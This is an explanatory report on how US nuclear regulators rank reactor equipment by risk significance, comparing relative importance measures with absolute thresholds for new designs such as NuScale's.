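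If a safety-related component still scores low, the analyst checks defence in depth, meaning several independent protections against the same accident. The analyst leaves out the component and any identical low-ranked ones in the same system, then counts the trains and systems that remain. For an event expected more than once in ten years, such as a reactor trip, at least three different trains or two redundant systems must remain. A large pipe break is far rarer and requires only one redundant automatic system. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's example, the low-pressure core spray pumps of a boiling water reactor can stay in the low class because other systems can also supply the water.

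If a component is significant, so are the function it supports and all the other components that support that function. A more detailed engineering review can later move some of these components to a lower class. Valve A is significant because it has to open. It is RISC-1 if it is safety-related and RISC-2 otherwise.

### A limit on the total increase in risk

The tests so far consider components one at a time, but an operator may relax the requirements for hundreds of them. The analyst therefore multiplies the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked components in the model by the same factor, such as 3 to 5, and recalculates CDF and LERF. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers such a widespread decline in reliability extremely unlikely, since staff would notice the extra failures and correct the cause long before it went that far.

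Whether the result is acceptable depends on absolute limits from NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174. NRC uses this guide for any proposal to change the design or operating conditions on which a plant's licence is based.

| Region | Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
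|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change even without a calculated total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider the change |

The change has to satisfy the limits for both measures. Even in Region III, if the total CDF appears to be considerably above 10⁻⁴, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk rather than increase it. NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries between regions blurred because the calculations are uncertain, and it reviews a proposal more closely as it approaches a boundary. Even a small increase in risk is approved only if the plant retains its defence in depth and safety margins and the operator monitors the effects of the change.

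Suppose an operator has classed both D and E as low, and their failure probabilities rise fivefold. The rise in either one alone would add 1.6×10⁻⁷ per year to CDF, but both together add 9.6×10⁻⁷, just inside Region III. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, and these common-cause failures also become five times as likely, the increase is about 5×10⁻⁶, well into Region II. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore tells analysts to raise the common-cause probabilities as well.

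Regulatory Guide 1.174 also has an appendix on importance measures, in which NRC, like its advisory committee, prefers recalculating the risk where possible. If an operator uses cut-offs instead, they should be "a function of the base case CDF and LERF rather than being fixed", and the operator should demonstrate how they relate to the limits in the table. NRC cites as an example a 1995 industry guide that suggested an FV of 0.05 for systems and 0.005 for components, values that don't correspond to any particular change in risk.

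The reactors that Siu and colleagues surveyed have CDFs from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the same threshold corresponds to different absolute risks at different plants. An FV of 0.005 is 2×10⁻⁸ accidents per year at the plant with the lowest CDF and 5×10⁻⁷ at the plant with the highest, a 25-fold difference. A RAW of 2 means that losing the component for a whole year would add 4×10⁻⁶ at the first plant, which is within Region II, and 10⁻⁴ at the second, which is ten times the lower limit of Region I. The difference is even greater for designs with much lower CDFs.

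The 2005 guideline only partly follows NRC's advice, since it starts with the same cut-offs for every plant. If the recalculated risk exceeds the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the analysts may need a lower FV cut-off, such as 0.0025, which would move more components into the significant class. This keeps a plant with a high CDF from relaxing its requirements too much. The guideline has no matching adjustment at this step to raise the cut-off for a plant with a very low CDF.

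EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, has proposed an absolute limit for pipes and other parts that hold pressure. A part could be in the low class if it contributed less than 10⁻⁶ per year to CDF and met the method's other criteria. This limit corresponds to an FV of 0.1, 20 times the usual cut-off, at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵, and to an FV of 0.01 at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴. NRC was questioning EPRI about the method in 2025.

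### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had raised the same problem, the importance of groups, in its letter of February 2000, while NRC was planning the new rule. It also listed two other limitations. The first was that the scores depend heavily on the scope and quality of the PRA. If a model covers fires, shutdown or human performance poorly, all the other scores are distorted too, because they are shares of an incomplete total.

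The other limitation was that the cut-offs varied from one application to another. In one application, a component was highly significant if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW was above 2, if its FV was above 0.1, or if its RAW was above 100. Some operators gave more weight to RAW than to FV. The committee wrote that the relationship of these choices to CDF and LERF was "unknown".

Replacing "or" with "and" changes how some components are classified. D and E, which are significant under the traditional rule, would no longer be highly significant, because their FV is below 0.005 and their RAW is far below 100. Valve A would qualify if the analyst used its common-cause RAW of 54, but not if they used its own RAW of 1.7.

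The committee's main concern was whether the final categories were robust, and it did not conclude that operators should abandon the measures. An expert panel makes the final decision, using its knowledge of the plant as well as the scores. The committee wanted the panel to understand the method's limitations and to receive sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods and an estimate of the effects on CDF and LERF. After nine pilot visits to plants preparing for the maintenance rule, NRC had already found that an expert panel was an appropriate and practical way to decide what was risk-significant.

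Under 10 CFR 50.69, the panel must include expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. It receives the importance scores, the sensitivity studies and the estimated total increase in risk, and compares them with operating experience. For valve A, it would check that the analysts had considered all of the valve's functions. It could not vote the valve into the low class, because the valve exceeded a cut-off in the model of internal events. If the panel thought the evaluation was wrong, it would have to ask for a new one. It can move a low-ranked component up if experience or the component's function justifies this. It also has discretion over components that are significant only in a PRA for another hazard or in a sensitivity study.

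The panel therefore only partly answers the committee's third objection. It can add contributors that the cut-off misses, but when the cut-off flags too many, the panel cannot use its engineering judgement to remove them, so the decision effectively rests on the number.

The committee noted that some operators were using Top Event Prevention Analysis, a method without importance measures. It identifies success paths, which are sets of components that prevent the accident if they all work. In the five-component plant, A, C and D form a success path because every cut set contains at least one of them. An operator could focus on keeping these three reliable and treat B and E as ordinary equipment, or choose B instead of A if B was easier to test. The selection must include at least one of D and E, whatever their FV and RAW, so that line of defence is always covered. For more protection, the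 operator could require two reliable components in every cut set that has at least two, which would mean selecting all five.

The committee agreed that the method might have desirable characteristics for defence in depth, and the work it cited had used the method to choose which check valves and air-operated valves to test. The drawback is that a success path must block every cut set, however little that set contributes to the risk. It must block the cut set of D and E as well as that of A and B, which is 125 times as frequent. A real model has so many rare cut sets that the analyst must leave some out, so this method needs its own cut-off.

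## Should a very safe plant be judged by relative or absolute measures?

Suppose the initiating event at the five-component plant occurs 0.0001 times a year instead of 0.01, while the components stay the same. The initiating event belongs to every cut set, so each one becomes a hundred times less frequent, and the base risk falls from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷ per year.

| Failed component | FV at both plants | RAW at both plants | CDF at the original plant | CDF at the safer plant |
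|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.498 | 50.3 | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.498 | 10.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 0.498 | 997 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| D or E | 0.004 | 2.99 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁷ |

FV and RAW don't change, because the top and bottom of each ratio shrink by the same factor. Conditional risk and Birnbaum importance fall a hundredfold.

D still counts as significant because its RAW is above 2. Yet with D out of action, the safer plant would have a CDF of only 3×10⁻⁷ per year, about 30 times lower than the original plant's CDF with everything working. By contrast, losing C would raise the safer plant's CDF to 10⁻⁴ per year, ten times the original plant's base CDF. A RAW cut-off of 2 puts C and D in the same class, although losing C would be serious at the safer plant and losing D would hardly matter.

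The usual cut-offs already correspond to different absolute risks at different operating plants. Here the difference is a hundredfold.

| | Base risk 10⁻⁵ | Base risk 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to CDF at an FV of 0.005 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 5×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Rise in CDF from a failure with a RAW of 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| A rise in CDF of 10⁻⁶, as a share of base risk | 10% | 1,000% |

At the safer plant, an FV of 0.005 corresponds to one accident in two billion reactor-years. Critics of relative cut-offs argue that testing and documenting equipment with so little effect on safety is wasteful.

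Critics of absolute cut-offs worry about the last row because a very safe plant could lose much of its safety margin (the gap between its estimated risk and the highest risk the regulator accepts) before anyone reacted. For example, removing B from the safer plant would multiply its CDF by more than ten, but the increase of 9.5×10⁻⁷ per year would still be in Region III of Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide's requirement for defence in depth might well prevent the change, but the risk limit would not. However, the safer plant without B would still have a CDF almost ten times lower than that of the original plant with B.

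### Six options for new reactors

The NRC faced this choice when companies applied to build a new generation of light water reactors. Donald Dube, a senior adviser in its Office of New Reactors, wrote the white paper *Options for Risk Metrics for New Reactors* (2009) for a public meeting on the subject. He compared seven new designs with operating plants and found that the new designs' estimated CDFs were typically 10 to 1,000 times lower. He expected difficulties mainly with rules that used absolute measures, and wrote that rules relying on FV and RAW "would appear to pose less of an issue".

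Many of the difficulties concerned the Reactor Oversight Process, NRC's system for grading operating plants. When inspectors find a fault, NRC estimates how much it raised the probability of core damage and gives the finding a colour: green up to 10⁻⁶, white up to 10⁻⁵, yellow up to 10⁻⁴ and red above that. Findings above green lead to extra inspections. To a good approximation, the increase is

increase in probability = (RAW − 1) × base risk × years out of action

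Dube applied this to a valve with a RAW of 5 that was out of action for 72 days, or 0.2 years. At an operating reactor with a base risk of 2×10⁻⁵, the outage raises risk by 1.6×10⁻⁵, which is yellow. At a new reactor with a base risk of 5×10⁻⁷, the outage raises risk by 4×10⁻⁷, which is green. The new reactor's valve would have to be out of action for about half a year to approach white.

The NRC also uses absolute thresholds to decide whether to send a team after an incident. At a typical operating reactor, a loss of grid power carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, which is enough for a special inspection. For one new design, Dube calculated a chance of 1 in 40 million, one-fortieth of the lowest threshold. Some new designs are deliberately insensitive to a loss of grid power, so this result is partly a success. But Dube found a similar pattern for a ruptured steam generator tube,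 which barely reached the threshold at one new design.

A third tool, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, tracks failures and outages of important safety equipment over three years. It weights each component by its Birnbaum importance, so the index shrinks along with the base risk. Two to four failures of the emergency diesel generators would turn the index white at an average operating plant, but at a new reactor it would often stay green even with a whole train permanently out of service.

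Dube tested the relative cut-offs by counting the basic events that exceeded them in the PRA of one new design and in NRC's model of one operating reactor.

| Basic events | New design | Operating reactor |
|---|---|---|
| FV above 0.005 | About 60 | About 40 |
| RAW above 2 | About 60 | About 70 |
| Common-cause RAW above 20 | About 25 | About 30 |

This was a rough comparison of two models, and Dube skipped a step the categorisation guideline requires, which is to add up the FVs of each component's events. The comparison supports his view that the cut-offs would sort a new plant's equipment in much the same way as an old plant's. It doesn't show that the 60 or so events deserve attention, because the number of significant components in the five-component plant also stays the same when its risk falls a hundredfold.

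Even the categorisation rule, 10 CFR 50.69, does not entirely avoid the problem, because its limits on the total increase in risk are absolute. Dube expected almost every increase at a new reactor to count as small.

He set out six ways to proceed.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the existing limits | Gives new reactors credit for their lower risk | Allows large relative increases, and oversight would rarely react |
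| 2. Use percentage limits for all reactors | Prevents large relative increases | Requires agreement on each plant's base risk and a revision of many rules |
| 3. Lower the absolute limits for new reactors | Makes oversight more sensitive | Treats equal risks to the public differently |
| 4. Combine absolute and relative limits | Addresses large relative increases and insensitive oversight | Complex to apply |
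| 5. Keep the limits but add one for increases in LRF at new reactors | Matches NRC's goals for reviewing new designs | Oversight would still rarely react |
| 6. Decide case by case | Allows time to gain operating experience | Operators would not know the rules in advance |

Options 2 to 4 also conflict with the reasoning behind the existing limits. NRC's staff chose 10⁻⁶ for Region III partly because they thought it was close to the smallest difference a PRA could resolve. An analyst could always find a valid change to the model that would cancel an increase of that size. This is a good reason not to base decisions on a difference of 10⁻⁸, but it also casts doubt on the estimate that a plant's whole base risk is 10⁻⁷.

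### Industry's reply

Biff Bradley, the director of risk assessment at the Nuclear Energy Institute, replied for the industry the following month in *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (Bradley 2009). He defended the existing limits, which NRC had derived from its goals for public risk. In 1990 NRC's commissioners had rejected a proposal to hold new reactors to a stricter CDF goal of 10⁻⁵. Bradley argued that stricter limits would penalise plants for being safer. Their operators, he said, would have less freedom and face enforcement over faults with essentially no effect on public health, and NRC's inspectors would spend their time on those faults.

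He also predicted confusion at sites with an old and a new reactor, where the public might not understand why similar findings had different significance. This argument supports the existing limits less clearly than he suggested, because under those limits Dube's valve is already yellow at one reactor and green at the other.

Bradley's evidence from operating plants was stronger. It did not support the fear that operators would use up all the available margin. Regulatory Guide 1.174 had allowed small increases in risk since 1998, but the industry's core damage frequencies had fallen. NRC had rarely approved a change outside the region of very small increases, and its staff often restricted or rejected changes that met the risk limits but weakened defence in depth.

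He also pointed out that the estimates for new reactors were incomplete. Designers had checked that their plants could withstand severe earthquakes, but had not included earthquakes in the calculated CDF. Once operators added these and other site-specific risks, the gap between old and new reactors would narrow.

If so, the relative scores would change as well. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave this warning about incomplete models in 2000. Suppose earthquakes add 10⁻⁶ per year to the risk of the safer five-component plant, through accidents that involve none of the five components. The base risk rises to 1.1×10⁻⁶ per year. D's RAW falls from 3 to 1.2, below the cut-off, and A's FV falls from 0.498 to 0.045, but the Birnbaum importance of both components stays the same.

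### Would operators use up the margin?

In September 2010 NRC's executive director for operations, R. W. Borchardt, asked the commissioners to decide. *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (SECY-10-0121; Borchardt, 2010) warned that the existing guidance might permit "a significant erosion of the enhanced safety" of new reactors. Regulatory Guide 1.174 defines a small increase in risk by reference to NRC's safety goals, not the plant's own risk. A series of approved changes could therefore remove much of what made a new design safer. In the oversight process, an operator's performance could decline a long way before NRC stepped in.

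When the Commission certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997, it said that it expected vendors and utilities to maintain the design's higher level of safety and that it might reconsider its rules if they did not. However, it acknowledged that nobody had a precise, quantified definition of the improvement in safety.

Borchardt offered three options: keep the guidance, work with outside groups to identify suitable changes, or introduce stricter numerical limits. He recommended the second, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought it was too early to choose but wanted stricter limits so that the public would benefit from safer designs. Industry still preferred no change, but its representative accepted that the rules for changing a new plant's design needed additional elements,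 according to the transcript NRC published of an October 2010 briefing.

The disagreement was partly about who should benefit from the extra safety. Absolute limits let an operator use some of it to allow longer repairs or less frequent tests, while relative limits keep more of it as protection for the public. Analysts can calculate how much protection each choice would leave, but not which is fairer.

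NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011) records the commissioners' votes on Borchardt's proposal and their individual opinions. William Magwood had "yet to hear a reasonable scenario" in which the enhanced safety would decline. He asked why an operator would want to reduce it, since many of the features that made new plants safer also made them more economical. He also did not object in principle to using some of the margin. NRC had routinely let existing plants use margin to increase their power output, and a new plant with less margin might still be far safer than an old one.

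Kristine Svinicki called regulating a safer fleet "a problem worth having" and wanted the staff to test their concerns on realistic cases. George Apostolakis, who had helped develop the differential importance measure, supported Borchardt's recommendation. He thought the NRC should know about significant changes in a new reactor's risk, but he also listed expectations that were in tension, since the Commission wanted new plants to keep larger margins and also to have more operational freedom.

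The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, questioned whether the absolute limits should stay fixed. The NRC's safety goals compare the risk from reactors with other risks in society. He argued that if other industries had become safer, it might be appropriate to change the numerical limits without changing the goals.

Magwood's question about incentives mainly concerns deliberate changes, which NRC usually has to approve. It is less reassuring about maintenance that gradually and unintentionally gets worse. He answered that inspectors could identify and pursue a performance problem whatever its colour, and that NRC had other enforcement tools.

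In March 2011 the Commission decided to keep the existing goals and limits for new reactors, pending further analysis. It added that reactors with larger margins "should have greater operational flexibility than current reactors". It also adopted Svinicki's suggestion and ordered tabletop exercises in which staff and outside participants would work through realistic faults and design changes.

### What the tabletop exercises found

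The exercises ran from May to October 2011. Borchardt (2012) reported in *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (SECY-12-0081) that the exercises showed no potentially significant loss of margin from risk-informed changes to a plant's licence.

Much of the protection came from fixed rules that apply whatever the calculated risk. For instance, an operator may use a PRA to justify a longer repair time, but never more than 30 days. The operator also may not voluntarily disable every train of a required safety function. The staff did find combinations of equipment outages that could raise the base risk tenfold or more if repeated, but considered them unlikely or unrealistic.

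EPRI's trial classification of equipment at a new pressurised water reactor spread it across the categories in much the same way as at the two operating reactors at the South Texas Project, although an expert panel had not yet reviewed the trial. Borchardt expected that the classification rule would not make new designs less safe, because relative importance is "independent of baseline risk".

The results for oversight were less reassuring. The staff took actual incidents from operating plants and recalculated their significance for new designs. One was a degraded reactor vessel head, part of the barrier that holds the reactor's coolant, similar to a 2002 case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The staff multiplied the accident frequencies by 100 to allow for what they could not analyse, but the finding was still only just white for the AP1000 design and green for the US-APWR. The white finding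 would have led to one extra inspection of about 40 hours, which the staff thought was too little.

The performance index was even less sensitive. For the U.S. EPR design, the index would have turned white only after more than 25 failed starts of the emergency diesel generators. A separate limit on the number of failures, which does not depend on the plant's CDF, would have applied after 12. For the US-APWR, the index would have stayed green until at least 14 failures of the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps, or more than 25 of the motor-driven ones. Borchardt concluded that the index would be largely ineffective for these designs.

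If the estimated base risk is right, 25 diesel failures might pose little danger to the public. But that estimate assumes the diesels are reliable, and 25 failures in three years would be evidence that they aren't. The failures might also indicate poor maintenance that affects other equipment. An index that flags a problem only when the calculated risk is large can therefore fail to give the early warning that oversight is meant to provide.

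Another weakness is that a modest difference between two models could change the response to an event. For a ruptured steam generator tube at an AP1000, the vendor's PRA result called for a special inspection. NRC's slightly more conservative model put the event just above the threshold at which the agency would also consider a larger team.

### Fixed rules or relative limits?

Borchardt wanted to keep the absolute thresholds for oversight and add fixed rules, which he called deterministic backstops. These rules might limit how long equipment could stay out of service, or require a stronger response to repeated failures and damaged barriers.

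The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to judge a finding's significance by the relative change in risk. In its simplest form, this approach would give Dube's valve the same colour at both reactors, because its failure raised the probability of core damage by 80% of a normal year's risk at each. The staff rejected the idea, saying that people inside and outside NRC had already identified obstacles to it and that it would effectively lower the thresholds for new reactors, which the Commission had not approved. They also thought fixed rules would be simpler.

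NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), which records the votes, shows that most of the debate by then was about these two alternatives. Apostolakis wrote that a backstop was "just a different form of a new threshold", so the staff could not reject relative measures merely because they created a new threshold. NRC had based the existing thresholds on the range of CDFs known at the time, and he asked why they should also suit reactors with much lower CDFs. He did not endorse the details of the committee's proposal, but noted that it would still give such reactors more flexibility.

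The new chairman, Allison Macfarlane, shared his concerns and found no technical basis for the backstops. Magwood still favoured absolute measures but wanted the staff to investigate relative ones. Svinicki supported the backstops and thought the exercises had confirmed that the existing thresholds were adequate.

In October 2012 the Commission rejected the staff's plan for backstops. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2012), the Commission's formal instructions, told the staff to give relative measures "additional consideration". The staff had to provide a technical evaluation, re-examine the advantages and disadvantages in Dube's white paper, and justify their conclusion if they still found relative measures unviable. They also had to supply a technical basis and examples for the backstops.

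In their next paper, SECY-13-0137, the staff again recommended qualitative measures to supplement the risk calculations for inspection findings, along with new performance indicators. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner approved the indicators but opposed the qualitative measures.

The 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 kept the absolute limits for licence changes, with the same Region III boundaries that Dube had questioned in 2009. The boundaries may have changed since then. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, a 2026 summary of regulatory notices, reports that NRC has issued a new guide to risk-informed changes.

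## How do absolute thresholds work in practice?

In 2015 the American company NuScale Power asked the NRC to let it choose significant equipment mainly by absolute risk. It needed a list of this equipment for its reliability assurance programme, which checks that significant equipment stays as reliable as the PRA assumes. The company designs small reactor modules that share a pool of water and can cool themselves in an emergency without pumps. Its early PRA put the CDF of one module at about 10⁻⁷ per year for internal events at full power. The traditional cut-offs, an FV above 0.005 or a RAW above 2, flagged about half the systems in the model as significant. The company argued that many of these systems did not control the risk.

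NRC staff had already accepted looser cut-offs for another very safe design, the Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor: an FV above 0.01, a RAW above 5 for a single event and a RAW above 50 for a common-cause event. These measures are still relative, so in the five-component plant they would keep A, B and C and drop D and E whether the base risk was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. NuScale instead replaced RAW with the conditional risk itself, measured in accidents per year.

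| Risk with the contributor failed | Cut-off for a component | Cut-off for a whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional CDF | 3×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Conditional LRF | 3×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

A contributor is a candidate for the significant class if it reaches any of these values, or if its FV is at least 0.20, regardless of its conditional risk. NRC staff approved the method in July 2016.

### Where the numbers come from

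NuScale Power noted that nobody had published a basis for the traditional cut-offs, and it derived its own cut-offs from Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide's Region II runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and NuScale's component cut-off of 3×10⁻⁶ is about halfway between these boundaries on a logarithmic scale. NuScale intended the factor of about three between the cut-off and the upper boundary as an allowance for uncertainty in the PRA.

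The staff asked why a factor of three was enough. NuScale replied that the 95th percentile of its core damage frequency estimate was less than about three times the mean. The staff then checked published results for operating plants and for two certified designs with passive safety systems, and found that the 95th percentile was always less than ten times the mean. They accepted the factor of three, although a factor of nine would also have passed their check.

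The staff also noticed that the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 apply to the increase in risk, while NuScale's cut-offs apply to the total risk after the failure. They did not object, because the increase is always smaller than the total. The difference is trivial for a plant with a base risk of 10⁻⁷, where a conditional CDF of 3×10⁻⁶ is an increase of 2.9×10⁻⁶.

The cut-off for a whole system is higher because losing a system normally does more damage than losing one component. The traditional RAW cut-offs make a similar allowance for common-cause failures, with a cut-off ten times higher than the one for individual components. NuScale used a smaller increase, from 3×10⁻⁶ for a component to 10⁻⁵ for a system, which kept the system cut-off a factor of ten below the NRC's goal for CDF.

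The LRF cut-offs are ten times lower than those for CDF, in line with the NRC's goal that a new reactor's containment should fail in no more than about one in ten core damage accidents. The system cut-off for LRF is 10⁻⁶, which is also the NRC's goal for the LRF of a new reactor, so it leaves no margin. A system could fall just below the cut-off even though losing it would raise the plant's LRF right up to the goal.

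NuScale based its FV cut-off on the traditional one, which represents a contribution of 5×10⁻⁸ per year at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵. At a CDF of 10⁻⁷, the same contribution is half of the total, so the equivalent cut-off would be 0.5. NuScale thought this was too high for FV's purpose, which is to find whatever makes up a large part of the risk, and reduced it to 0.20 without a calculation to support that value.

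This rule is looser than the traditional cut-off of a RAW of 2 at NuScale's own plant, where a conditional CDF of 3×10⁻⁶ corresponds to a RAW of 30. But it is stricter at an operating plant with a base risk of 10⁻⁵, where a RAW of 2 means a conditional CDF of 2×10⁻⁵, nearly seven times NuScale's cut-off.

The two kinds of test also treat hazards differently. For the absolute test, the analyst adds up the conditional risk from all hazards, including fires, floods and shutdown, and compares the total with the cut-off. If the model covers only internal events, and these probably make up a tenth of the plant's risk, the analyst can reduce the cut-offs to a tenth of their usual values. FV is applied to each hazard and operating mode separately, so a component that dominates the flood risk stands out even if floods contribute little to the total.

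### The rule at the safer five-component plant

The version of the five-component plant with a base risk of 10⁻⁷ is close to the plant NuScale had in mind.

| Failed component | Conditional CDF | FV | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.498 | Yes, on both tests |
| B | 10⁻⁶ | 0.498 | Yes, on FV only |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | 0.498 | Yes, on both tests |
| D or E | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0.004 | No |

B shows why NuScale kept a relative test as a backup. If B were out of action all year, CDF would still be a hundredth of the NRC's goal, so the absolute test does not flag it. Yet B contributes to about half of the remaining risk and would still be an obvious place to look for improvements. Lowering the FV threshold from 0.5 to 0.20 also matters, because B's FV of 0.498 would have fallen just below the higher threshold.

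D and E each fall below the threshold individually, but losing both would raise CDF to 10⁻⁴. The system cut-off would capture this if both belonged to one system, or if the model included a common cause that disabled both. If they belonged to different systems and failed independently, the rule would not account for the protection they provide together.

A fixed FV cut-off has the same weakness as any other relative measure, because it takes no account of how small the total risk is. If the initiating event became another hundred times rarer, the base risk would fall to 10⁻⁹. Even C would then have a conditional CDF of only 10⁻⁶, so no component would qualify on the absolute test. A, B and C would all still qualify on FV, although each would contribute only 5×10⁻¹⁰ per year.

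### What dropped off the list

The new rule's cut-off was fifteen times higher than the one it replaced, but it reduced the number of significant systems in NuScale's preliminary model by only about a quarter. When the staff asked for examples, NuScale Power listed four functions that no longer counted as significant, based on its September 2015 model.

| Function | Why NuScale thought its loss mattered little |
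|---|---|
| AC power | Several safety-related systems must fail before the plant needs equipment that runs on it |
| DC power | Without it, safety equipment moves to its fail-safe position and does its job |
| Demineralised water | It is one of two water sources for an injection system that is itself a backup |
| Containment isolation after core damage | Core damage is already rarer than the LRF cut-off |

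The last entry follows because a large release requires core damage first, so LRF can't exceed CDF, however badly the containment performs. If CDF is 10⁻⁷, even a complete failure to isolate the containment can't raise LRF to the cut-off of 3×10⁻⁷. At a plant this safe, the absolute test therefore can't flag the containment, which is the last barrier between a damaged core and the public. NuScale pointed out that the NRC's separate rules for equipment that is not safety-related include a goal for containment performance. This case illustrates why the protection of a barrier should not depend on a risk score alone.

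The injection system that uses the demineralised water stayed on the list only because of its FV for large releases. The backstop affected the results for NuScale's own model as well as for the invented plant.

NuScale also tested the low-ranked systems as a group. It assumed that every system had failed except those that were significant, safety-related or covered by the NRC's rules for important equipment outside the safety-related class. CDF and LRF rose but stayed below NuScale's own cut-offs and the limits on a plant's total risk in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The study is less informative about safety-related systems that dropped off the list, because NuScale assumed they still worked.

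The staff also asked whether NuScale had tried other cut-offs to see how much the list would change. NuScale had not. It answered that it had derived the cut-offs from NRC guidance, not from its own results, and that they were reasonable because they were below the NRC's safety goals. That answer justifies the level of risk, but it doesn't show whether a cut-off of 2×10⁻⁶ or 5×10⁻⁶ would have produced nearly the same list or a very different one.

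### The conditions on NRC's approval

The staff attached four conditions to the approval. It covers only NuScale's design. The method identifies candidates, and the final decision must also consider uncertainty, defence in depth, safety margins and ordinary engineering analysis. The PRA must be technically adequate and cover all hazards and operating modes. It must also account for the effect of other modules and shared equipment.

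The fourth condition, which is the most important for a ranking, is that an analyst may derive cut-offs for importance measures from the absolute ones only if CDF is very low, at about 10⁻⁷ per year or less. The staff explained that if a hazard turned out to have a much higher CDF than 10⁻⁷, the same scaling would give an FV cut-off below 0.20. At a CDF of 10⁻⁶, for example, a contribution of 5×10⁻⁸ is an FV of 0.05.

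They left some practical questions to later reviews, such as how to combine the scores of a component's basic events. As the example of valve A showed, the method used to combine them can determine whether a component exceeds a cut-off.

NuScale Power distrusted relative scores at such low frequencies. It wrote that below about one accident in a million years, the dominant contributors might be asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or unpredictable human actions, and a small change in the model's assumptions could rearrange the ranking. Analysts could be reasonably confident that the risk was very low without knowing what it mostly consisted of. An absolute cut-off is meant to protect the conclusion that the risk is very low without requiring analysts to know its main sources. It works only if the model has not left out anything that would make the total much larger.

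### The method in the US460 review

NuScale used the method again for the US460, a later and more powerful version of its design. NuScale's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* (2022), a chapter of the application, still uses conditional CDF and LRF but replaces the single cut-off for FV with one that depends on the calculated CDF or LRF. It also sets a floor, so a component is not significant if its calculated contribution is below 10⁻¹⁰ per year for CDF and 10⁻¹¹ per year for LRF. NRC therefore says the application only partially incorporates the 2016 method.

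The floor deals with the problem of the plant whose base risk fell to 10⁻⁹, but only at extremely small values. A contribution of 10⁻¹⁰ per year, or one accident in ten billion years of operation, is ten thousand times smaller than 10⁻⁶, which NRC's staff once considered close to the smallest difference a PRA could resolve.

NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* is the staff's review of the chapter as NuScale had revised it by April 2025. The staff asked whether errors in modelling an extremely low CDF could cause NuScale to class a significant contributor as insignificant. NuScale replied that it scaled the FV cut-offs to keep the same level of absolute risk and added more margin as the risk decreased. The staff accepted this answer, confirmed that the application met all four conditions from 2016, and approved the method for every hazard and operating mode.

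The results look plausible. In about 90% of the core damage scenarios for internal events at full power, the emergency cooling system only partly activates, and NuScale classed that system as significant. For large releases in the same model, only the system that detects a fault and starts the safety equipment qualified as significant, and no operator action did.

But the fourth condition requires a low CDF, and the evidence that CDF is low comes from the same model that produces the scores. The NRC acknowledged that the design was incomplete and that there were no written operating procedures or operating experience. The uncertainty range covered only the input values, not the structure of the model, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The staff were still satisfied that the low estimate reflected a deliberate effort to remove the main causes of core damage in older designs. They also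 had sensitivity studies. In one, setting every human error probability to its 95th percentile multiplied CDF by 2.8 and LRF by 6.4, and both stayed within the NRC's goals. Such a study supports the claim that the total is low, but it is weaker evidence that the list of significant equipment would stay the same.

Some of the contributors that NuScale warned about in 2015 are missing from the US460 model. NuScale reviewed the accident sequences for cases in which a confused operator might make the accident worse, found none that it considered credible, and left such errors out. It did not model sabotage either. These exclusions may be reasonable, but the missing contributors can't be scored with either an absolute or a relative test.

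The review's treatment of DC power shows how much depends on matters outside the ranking. DC power had dropped off the list in 2015, but the NRC treats the US460's DC system as important to safety because it helps keep the fuel within its design limits. The DC system holds the emergency cooling system's vent valves closed. The operator will have to monitor the DC system under the maintenance rule and control its availability.

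A component's FV also depends on which total the analyst uses. In this design, a crane moves each module to another part of the pool for refuelling, and a dropped module accounts for more than 34% of total CDF. A conventional reactor has no such accident because its vessel stays in place. Suppose a valve is involved in 25% of the remaining risk. If the analyst pooled all hazards and operating modes, the valve's FV would be only about 0.16, below the 2016 cut-off of 0.20. Calculating FV separately for each hazard and operating mode prevents module drops from lowering the valve's FV in this way.

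### Reactors without a core damage frequency

CDF is not a natural measure for every reactor; in some molten-salt designs, for instance, the fuel is already liquid. In 2019, the Nuclear Energy Institute published a different method, NEI 18-04, for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. In *SSC risk significance in risk-informed, performance-based licensing of non-LWRs*, Lin (2023) describes how the method identifies significant equipment and argues that one of its tests is faulty.

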